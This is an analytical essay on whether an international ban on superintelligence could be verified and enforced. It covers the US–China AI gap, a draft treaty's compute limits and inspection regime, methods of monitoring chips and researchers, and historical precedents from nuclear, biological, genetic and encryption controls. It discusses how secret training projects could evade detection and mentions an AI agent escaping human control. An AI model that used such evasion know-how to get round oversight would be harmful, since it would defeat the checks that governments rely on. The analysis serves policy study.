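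Qian and ChinaTalk mostly discuss the most advanced models, but China could become more powerful through AI without leading in those. *Two Loops* (2026), published by USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy that relies on wide adoption. Most of China's leading developers publish details of their models and charge much less than their American competitors. As a result, more people use and adapt these models, which helps Chinese developers improve them faster. During a slowdown, American companies would have fewer new capabilities to justify their higher prices.

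Open-weight releases also spread dangerous capabilities. Bessent warned in October that models with 80 or 90% of American capabilities could become available anywhere without safeguards, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*. The United States could not recall those models by slowing its own development. But this danger comes from systems well short of superintelligence, and Chinese developers are already releasing them even though the United States has not slowed down. The popularity of their models has also not earned Chinese companies enough to match American investment. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

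Secret progress is harder to rule out. Most of the evidence on the gap comes from released models, which would not reveal a military programme or a company that had stopped publishing. Chinese companies now have commercial reasons to release models quickly, but their government could order them to stop. Its Commerce Ministry has reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and Trivium China, a research firm, thinks these talks could change how Chinese companies release weights. If the companies published less, American officials would find it harder to tell whether the United States was still ahead. Secrecy would not ease China's chip shortage, though, so the country would have to pool most of its compute in one project to compensate.

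Military use may be the most serious concern. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan noted that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence, and that Chinese models still lagged by several months or more. A country might gain an advantage without leading in research if it puts a slightly older model to use faster than its rival. In May, Sacks predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. This is a good reason for the United States to strengthen its defences, and a reason for any ban to leave existing defensive tools alone, as most proposals to prevent superintelligence would.

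The worry is stronger if AI is about to automate much of AI research. If research has become twice as fast, as METR estimated for one company, a seven-month lead amounts to 14 months of progress at the old pace. If Chinese developers automated much of their research while American developers were pausing, they might gain a lead too large for the Americans to close. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could instead secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures, though the lower end of its range is close to IFP's estimate of the lead from compute alone.

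### What Beijing and Washington have said

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see both Amodei's proposal and Johnson's opposition to a moratorium as attempts to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, argued that the Americans had become nervous as Chinese models improved. "No company will actually slow down," he said, because each one wants its rivals to hold back while it carries on.

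This reading has some basis, since Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and distillation alongside a slower pace. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States wanted to use a pause to preserve its advantage. But Ma's prediction was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some of their work. Ma and Sacks each expect the other country's developers to keep going.

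The Chinese government has been more open to cooperation than these experts. In September, its Foreign Ministry responded to the slowdown debate by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but also called for all parties to develop AI for good. In November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an article on threats to human survival. Such an article can show which concerns the leadership is willing to discuss publicly, but it does not commit the government to limiting AI development.

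The American record is mixed as well. Johnson rejected an international agency to regulate AI, but he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another". Sacks supported limited talks in May and recalled that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump ruled out a slowdown during the same visit, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent described plans for such a system in October. It could help the two governments respond to an AI agent that had escaped human control, but it would not stop either from building a more capable agent.

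Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a narrower account from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails".

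The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to overseas computing power took effect the day they met, over China's objections. In these public accounts, the two governments commit to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither offers to slow development if the other does the same, so nobody has yet tested Sacks's claim that China would not stop.

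## Whether a ban could be checked and enforced

If premise 4 is right, an American or Chinese offer to stop would mean little, because nobody could check that the other side had stopped, or force it to stop. The most detailed attempt to show how governments could check and enforce a ban is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who describe its numbers as best guesses.

### What the draft treaty would require

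The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two would form an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². A developer seeking approval would have to disclose its code, its data and the compute it expected to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, after checking that the run used only techniques on an approved list. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and under this cap people could keep using them but not change them much.

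Most current uses of AI would stay legal. Anyone could train a model below 10²² FLOP without telling anybody, and companies could keep running existing chatbots in monitored data centres. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would continue. The technical body could also exempt projects it considered safe, including self-driving cars, from the compute limits.

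To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. States would register these clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

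An appendix to the draft describes a slower timetable, which starts with the largest clusters because they are the easiest to find and could break the limit fastest:

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would register it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
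| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume low-precision arithmetic and efficient use, which make each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier calculations for Grok 4.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, which would give those states a reason to join. China is developing its own supply chain, which complicates the task, but Scher and colleagues still think it is feasible.

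Limits on compute would eventually fail if methods kept improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Each state would have to punish violations by its own researchers and companies severely enough to deter them.

A member country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, though no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action against the project, with military force as a last resort. A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it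 would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

Scher and colleagues expect that governments would accept all this only in stages. In their illustration, the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and early research on verification. They then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential disclosures every year and notify each other of large training runs. They test inspections and negotiate limits only after those steps. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

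### How inspectors would tell what chips are doing

Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is being used for, since the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a prohibited model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into checking that declared work is what its owner claims and checking that nobody is doing undeclared work. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both without the others.

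| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other measurements reveal undeclared computing | Needs development |
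| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or reveal something by accident | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking uncover secret work | Already in use |

The sensor layer shows how such checks might work. A company would declare the code and data it had used and the model it had produced. Inspectors would then rerun random parts of the training on chips they trusted, to see if they got nearly the same results. Meters in the data centre would record the chips' power use, and inspectors would use this to estimate how much computing the chips had done. If the declared work accounted for nearly all of it, little would be left for a secret training run. However, the estimate would have a margin of error, so a small violation could go undetected.

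Developers would also want to protect their code and weights from the inspectors, who might work for a rival government. One solution is a secure computer centre, guarded by both sides, that would take in the developer's data and release only a short verdict on compliance. Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to do something similar electronically. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic.

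The existing chip features are much less reassuring against a hostile state. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of such technology. Designers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors and taps avoid some of these problems because engineers could fit them to existing chips, though a strict regime might need one for every chip.

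Scher and colleagues expected robust security features in chips to take two to five years to develop, and longer to deploy. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access, and any chips the inspectors could not verify would have to stay switched off. Progress since that estimate seems modest. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) still classed locating chips by how quickly they respond to trusted servers as a novel method. It classed on-site inspection as established but invasive.

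At first, then, a treaty would depend heavily on the three layers that involve people. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project and they worked independently, at least one would expose it 66% of the time, and six such layers would do so 88% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and good counter-intelligence could weaken all three human layers at once. A cheating state would also exploit the weakest part of the monitoring, so near-perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a hidden one had a good chance of escaping notice.

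The two proposals also differ in scale. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the draft treaty's prohibition threshold and a thousand times its monitoring threshold. Their findings therefore support a ban on frontier training more than they support the finer controls that Scher and colleagues want.

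### Secret projects and military sites

The most serious threat is a state that signs the treaty and secretly violates it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s, because the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. The agencies could probably find a site with 10,000, but their chances are unclear at 1,000 chips and poor below 100.

Smuggling makes this worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have already reached China illegally. At the speeds assumed in the draft, 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months. Using that many chips unnoticed would be hard, but the figures show why Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones.

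A secret project would also need many staff, any of whom might reveal it, particularly if they thought it could kill everyone. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues, and probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Leaks will become less likely as AI takes over more of the work, although a secret data centre would still need people to build and run it.

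Military sites are harder to check, because armed forces own computers they do not want foreigners to see. The draft would allow less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automated checks. But the automated methods are the least ready, so at first the draft would offer the weakest assurance at the sites where a state would be most likely to hide something. Its fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify, but a military that refused inspectors might refuse that too.

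Researchers often set these political obstacles aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements through hardware, covers technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. That scope is reasonable, but evidence of technical feasibility alone cannot refute premise 4.

### Restricting research means watching people

Research leaves far fewer physical traces than large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's analysis of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, and the draft treaty would let people own twice as much computing power without monitoring.

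A research ban would therefore depend mostly on tracking researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of them matter, with a range from thousands, counting only those at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers. He lists 28 possible ways to check or encourage compliance, including interviews, auditors inside companies, monitoring software on work computers, automated code review, sting operations, and polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that some of these methods are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

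A libertarian could object that this regime would police ideas and place thousands of people under surveillance, including some who had done nothing wrong. The main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this is compatible with freedom of speech. The Supreme Court might have ruled on it after a magazine tried in 1979 to publish how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

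Scher replies that a ban does not need to catch everyone. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more compute, which makes them easier to detect. Most people and companies also obey the law, and investors would have little reason to fund illegal work. He guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Without that drop, the compute needed for a Grok 4-class training run would fall below 10²⁴ FLOP in 5.7 years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenfold drop would extend this to 57 years. But Scher calls his estimate speculative, and a few talented people might make a disproportionate share of the progress.

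Automated research is a greater problem for the draft treaty now than when the draft appeared. The treaty concentrates on training and leaves existing models running, because in August 2025 they seemed unlikely to be able to do enough research to bring superintelligence much closer. METR's findings at Anthropic cast doubt on that assumption. If governments signed the treaty today, inspectors might have to check what permitted models were being used for, which Scher and colleagues had warned would be harder than checking whether anyone was training a new one. Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models and screening their output for banned research. He thinks people would have fewer legal objections to close surveillance of AI systems than of human researchers.

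### Who would punish a violator

Detecting a violation does not stop it. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, mainly reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council and leaves states to act. The United States and China could probably put enough pressure on most other countries, but no institution has authority over those two. Hanson therefore thinks lasting control would in effect require a world government.

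Under the draft's voting rules, a challenge inspection needs consensus on an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention does not let a suspected state refuse one. Even so, Scher notes that no member of the convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

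The other side could still respond to a veto. In nuclear inspections, a state's refusal to cooperate leads others to presume that it is hiding something, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a violation in itself. The other government could then impose sanctions, cut off supplies or resume its own programme. The threat to resume is credible because that government could carry it out without anyone else's consent. But it would deter only a state that feared a race more than it wanted to win one.

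A government could also leave the agreement openly and quickly. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could pass the draft's training limit in under three hours. Passing the limit would not necessarily produce superintelligence, and the other side would know at once, but it would have little time to respond if the remaining steps were short. Scher and colleagues considered having the world's AI chips destroyed, which could give other states a decade or more of warning, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They mention devices that would let each country disable the other's clusters as an optional safeguard.

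### What the United States and the Soviet Union accepted

Proponents of an AI treaty often cite the agreements that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's nuclear forces. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiations, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Scher and colleagues describe how intrusive it was. The two sides exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons, even though an enemy could use them to choose targets. They shared almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's spy satellites, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

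The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed inspectors to keep a permanent watch outside certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh large vehicles that left and sometimes X-ray them. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors learned to tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

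These examples refute the claim that rival powers will never accept inspectors at their most sensitive sites, but they are weaker evidence that inspection would work for AI. A missile has one main purpose, whereas an inspector could count every chip in a building and still not know what the chips are computing. There are also millions of AI chips, many of them in private hands. A model is also easier to steal than a missile, because an inspector who could copy its weights would have the model itself.

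*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no equivalent of the neutron test, because no measurement can reliably show in advance that a system will do harm. A compute threshold partly avoids this problem, since inspectors would only need to know how much computing a run had used. Chips are in some respects even easier to control, because only a few factories can make the best ones, large numbers of them need a great deal of electricity, and they usually go out of use within a few years.

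The hardest difference to overcome is that a ban on superintelligence could tolerate less cheating than START I could. START I left both countries with thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much. Scher and colleagues think a single secret superintelligence would be a catastrophe. They acknowledge that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop four states from acquiring nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew from the treaty, and the other three never signed it.

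Arms treaties also end. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites reports that the United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and that Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to START I, in 2023. The INF Treaty had nevertheless constrained both sides for about three decades, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which dated from 1972, for almost as long.

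### How much assurance is enough

A ban may not need perfect verification, even if one violation could be fatal, because a state can prefer to stop without being certain that its rival will. In the higher-risk version of the two-player game described earlier, each side should stop if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. Even imperfect inspections might give it that much confidence.

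In the lower-risk version, each side gains 5 by building while its rival stops, so trust alone is not enough. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a secret project, the penalty would have to exceed 10, the value of winning the race. If they had a 90% chance, a penalty of about 6 would deter cheating. Verification is therefore needed most when a government thinks superintelligence is fairly safe, but no court could impose such a penalty on the United States or China. Premise 4 is strong in that case and much weaker if both governments are afraid of superintelligence.

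The level of assurance needed also depends on how long the ban must last. Baker and colleagues think preventing a particular capability indefinitely is probably unviable, because chips become more numerous and methods more efficient. They would use verification mainly to oversee the frontier while people prepare defences. For example, a ban with a hypothetical 5% chance of failing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

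Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until certain conditions are met, such as years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. They expect this could take decades, and think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. A treaty that collapsed after ten years would not have prevented superintelligence permanently, but it would have achieved their aim if researchers had met the conditions by then. If they had not, governments would face the same danger again, with ten more years' production of chips.

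## What earlier attempts to restrain technologies show

The futility argument also has a historical version, which holds that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology, so nobody will stop superintelligence. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) asks whether all AI researchers could agree never to build AI, and answers "never". Its evidence is nuclear research, where a few people may have sabotaged the work but enough others carried on. Several counter-examples refute the universal claim. It is more useful to ask which technologies people have managed to restrain, for how long, and how closely superintelligence resembles them.

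### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control the atomic bomb came before it existed, when the physicist Leó Szilárd tried in the late 1930s to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret so that Germany could not use it. He did not oppose an American bomb, and he later worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that tested the first one in July 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One credits Szilárd with limited or ambiguous success at best. Another describes how Soviet spies got round the Manhattan Project's secrecy.

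Once it had the bomb, the United States offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a government committee proposed an international authority that would control all the materials and plants needed to make atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning nuclear weapons first and checking compliance afterwards. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

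The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on documents from Stalin's files. Ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

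That looks like an example of premise 3, but competition was only one of the causes. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure overdetermined. The two governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost hope in the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying on the outcome of a single episode, which one large shock could have changed. They find it more instructive that influential people in a country with a monopoly on the bomb seriously considered giving it up.

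One reason the Soviet Union rejected the plan, Boudreaux argues in an analysis that Hatz summarises, was that it would have preserved American dominance. Chinese experts have made the same complaint about Amodei's proposal for a slower pace. The American planners also misjudged inspection, which bears on premise 4. They thought it was a poor way to control atomic energy and preferred international ownership, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency now relies on inspection, as a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, points out.

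The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognised five nuclear powers, and nearly every other state promised not to acquire the weapons and to accept inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are now nine, including four that the treaty failed to stop. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes, and South Africa dismantled a small arsenal it had already built. The treaty was not the only reason for this restraint, because American protection also gave some states less reason to want a bomb.

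Boudreaux thinks the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to keep them from spreading. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. That is encouraging for chip controls. But a ban on superintelligence has to prevent the first one from being built. Nobody managed that with the atomic bomb, and the treaty only limited the bomb's spread once it existed.

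### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, prohibited its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but provided for no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions about the programme but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

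The Biopreparat case is strong evidence for premise 4 where a treaty has no means of checking compliance. It also weakens the hope that a secret AI project would soon be exposed because it needs a large staff. Biopreparat's employees kept its secrets for well over a decade, although they lived in a closed society that punished disclosure severely.

Most other states seem to have given up biological weapons, or never wanted them. Disease acts slowly and unpredictably, and it can spread to the attacker's own troops and population, so military planners with nuclear weapons or modern conventional forces had little to gain from it. The Biological Weapons Convention may have held among most of its members because it required them to give up weapons they didn't greatly value.

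### Recombinant DNA, cloning and edited babies

Biologists have restrained their own work more than once. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that had never carried them. The suspension lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years.

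Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, though in 1977 a San Francisco laboratory trying to clone the insulin gene used bacterial DNA that the institutes had not yet approved. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, credits the strength of this control to public funding and a small, close community of researchers, but adds that nobody can be sure whether the scientists managed the danger well or were lucky. Asilomar is a good precedent for a pause with conditions for ending it, which is what the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for. But the biologists met their conditions within months, while Scher and colleagues expect that meeting theirs could take decades.

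Reproductive cloning, which would create a child with the same genes as an existing person, became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries have prohibited it, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, but the United States still has no federal ban. No case has been confirmed in the nearly three decades since Dolly was announced. A company linked to a religious sect said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby but never provided proof, and nobody has made a credible claim since.

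Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No one is known to have repeated the experiment. The authorities acted only after the births, because a small team could do the work with ordinary laboratory equipment.

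These two restraints have held fairly well, but few people had much to gain by breaking them. Cloning would carry a high risk to the child and offer most parents no advantage over other fertility treatments. Scientists do not yet know how to edit embryos for intelligence or strength. If they learned how, competition between parents or countries might make the restraint much harder to maintain.

### Strong encryption

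*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists cryptography alongside nuclear, chemical and biological technologies as a source of lessons for governing AI. Of the six cases, the attempt to restrain cryptography failed most clearly. The American government classed strong encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s it generally let companies export encryption software only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all.

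In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let anyone strongly encrypt email, and copies soon appeared abroad. US prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters later exported the code of a newer version as printed books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned them back into computers. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its export restrictions on commercial encryption products.

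Two of the four premises fit this case well. Nobody could recall the copies of encryption software (premise 1), and cheaper computing undermined a fixed limit on key length (premise 2). In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days on spare computers, so exported American software could no longer protect its users from ordinary criminals. The restrictions became more expensive for American companies every year as foreign competitors sold stronger products. The restrictions still had some effect, since many commercial products used weak encryption for most of the decade.

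### Where superintelligence fits

The entries below are rough judgements about each technology at the time when people tried to restrain it.

| Technology | Cost of entry | Visibility | Expected profit or military gain | Capable actors | Harm to the user himself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Billions of dollars | High: large plants and test explosions | Very large military gain | A few states, later dozens | Retaliation by another nuclear power |
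| Biological weapons | Low to moderate | Low: plants resemble civilian ones | Doubtful military gain | Many states | Infection of his own side |
| Recombinant DNA | Low for a university | Low, though scientists publish results | Large profits, mostly unproven in 1974 | Dozens of laboratories, later thousands | Possible infection of laboratory staff |
| Reproductive cloning | Moderate | Low until a birth | Small | Specialised laboratories and clinics | Prison or disgrace |
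| Heritable genome editing | Low to moderate | Low until a birth | Small so far | Many laboratories | Prison or disgrace |
| Strong encryption | Almost nothing | Very low | Large profits, some military value | Anyone who can program | None |
| Superintelligence | Probably billions of dollars now, but falling | High for large training runs, low for research | Potentially larger than any of these | A handful of companies now | Possibly fatal |

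Nearly every entry in the last row is disputed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts the "very high barriers" to nuclear weapons with the low and declining barriers to AI, where frontier development costs hundreds of millions of dollars but is accessible to many actors. In chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) instead likens the enormous amounts of computing that powerful general AI requires, by the only known way of making it, to enriched uranium, because such computing is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Both descriptions can be accurate at different times, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

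They also disagree about how visible AI development is. *The Tragedy of Productivity* calls it "fundamentally unverifiable", because developers can train in secret and copy weights instantly. Aguirre replies that hardware is easy to count and audit, and that chips, unlike uranium, can have built-in security features, such as limits on which other chips they connect to. "Fundamentally unverifiable" is too strong for a training run that draws tens of megawatts, but close to true for an experiment on eight chips. Zaidi and Dafoe take a middle position. They judge that governments can verify nuclear developments more easily than AI developments, and can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry.

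The expected gain from AI may be the feature least favourable to restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being useful. This matters because, according to Boudreaux, the superpowers agreed to limit proliferation after reaching a stalemate of that kind. AI also brings prestige and commercial revenue, and private companies do most of the work, whereas states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

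AI is easier to restrain for now because only a few companies in two countries lead the field, fewer than the number of laboratories that could splice genes when the Asilomar conference met. Whether the number of leading companies stays small depends on premise 2.

The deepest dispute is over harm to the user. Aguirre expects artificial general intelligence to be "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", so that whoever built it would lose control to it. If he is right, AI builders have more reason to hold back than builders had in any of the six cases. But many developers don't believe this, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has demonstrated it to them. Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that regulation works best when it responds to concrete examples of harm and works badly when it rests on vague, broad fears. He counts AI among the cases where it works badly.

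Superintelligence is currently closest to nuclear weapons in cost, visibility and military gain. If a few ordinary chips became enough to build it, it would resemble encryption, and the attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s would be a better guide than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to whether regulation could work.

### Technologies people gave up despite the incentives

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that restraint is much more common than proponents of the futility argument assume. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have greatly slowed, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering, recreational drugs and much medical research. American regulators, for example, barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed 500,000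 people a year worldwide. Countries have also barely pursued human genetic modification, which she thinks would make them more competitive, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as powerful as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, and nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. She infers from the neglect of such a valuable discovery that the pressure to develop a technology is finite and that people make real choices about it.

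Grace makes a different argument about superintelligence itself. She argues that nobody needs a treaty to prevent the manufacture of machines that only hurt their owners. If superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, a person might build it by mistake but would have no economic reason to. The world "coordinates" on not eating sand in the same way, because nearly everyone understands that eating it is a bad idea. This counters the claim that restraint is futile, but only for people who accept her premise about the danger. Grace acknowledges that the relevant people might be firmly committed to a mistaken view, or might profit before the harm arrived.

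AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases in more detail. It reports that cooling the planet by geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Several countries have banned nuclear power or made it prohibitively expensive, and regulation has raised American construction costs tenfold. The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought the covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been tested and approved in the usual way.

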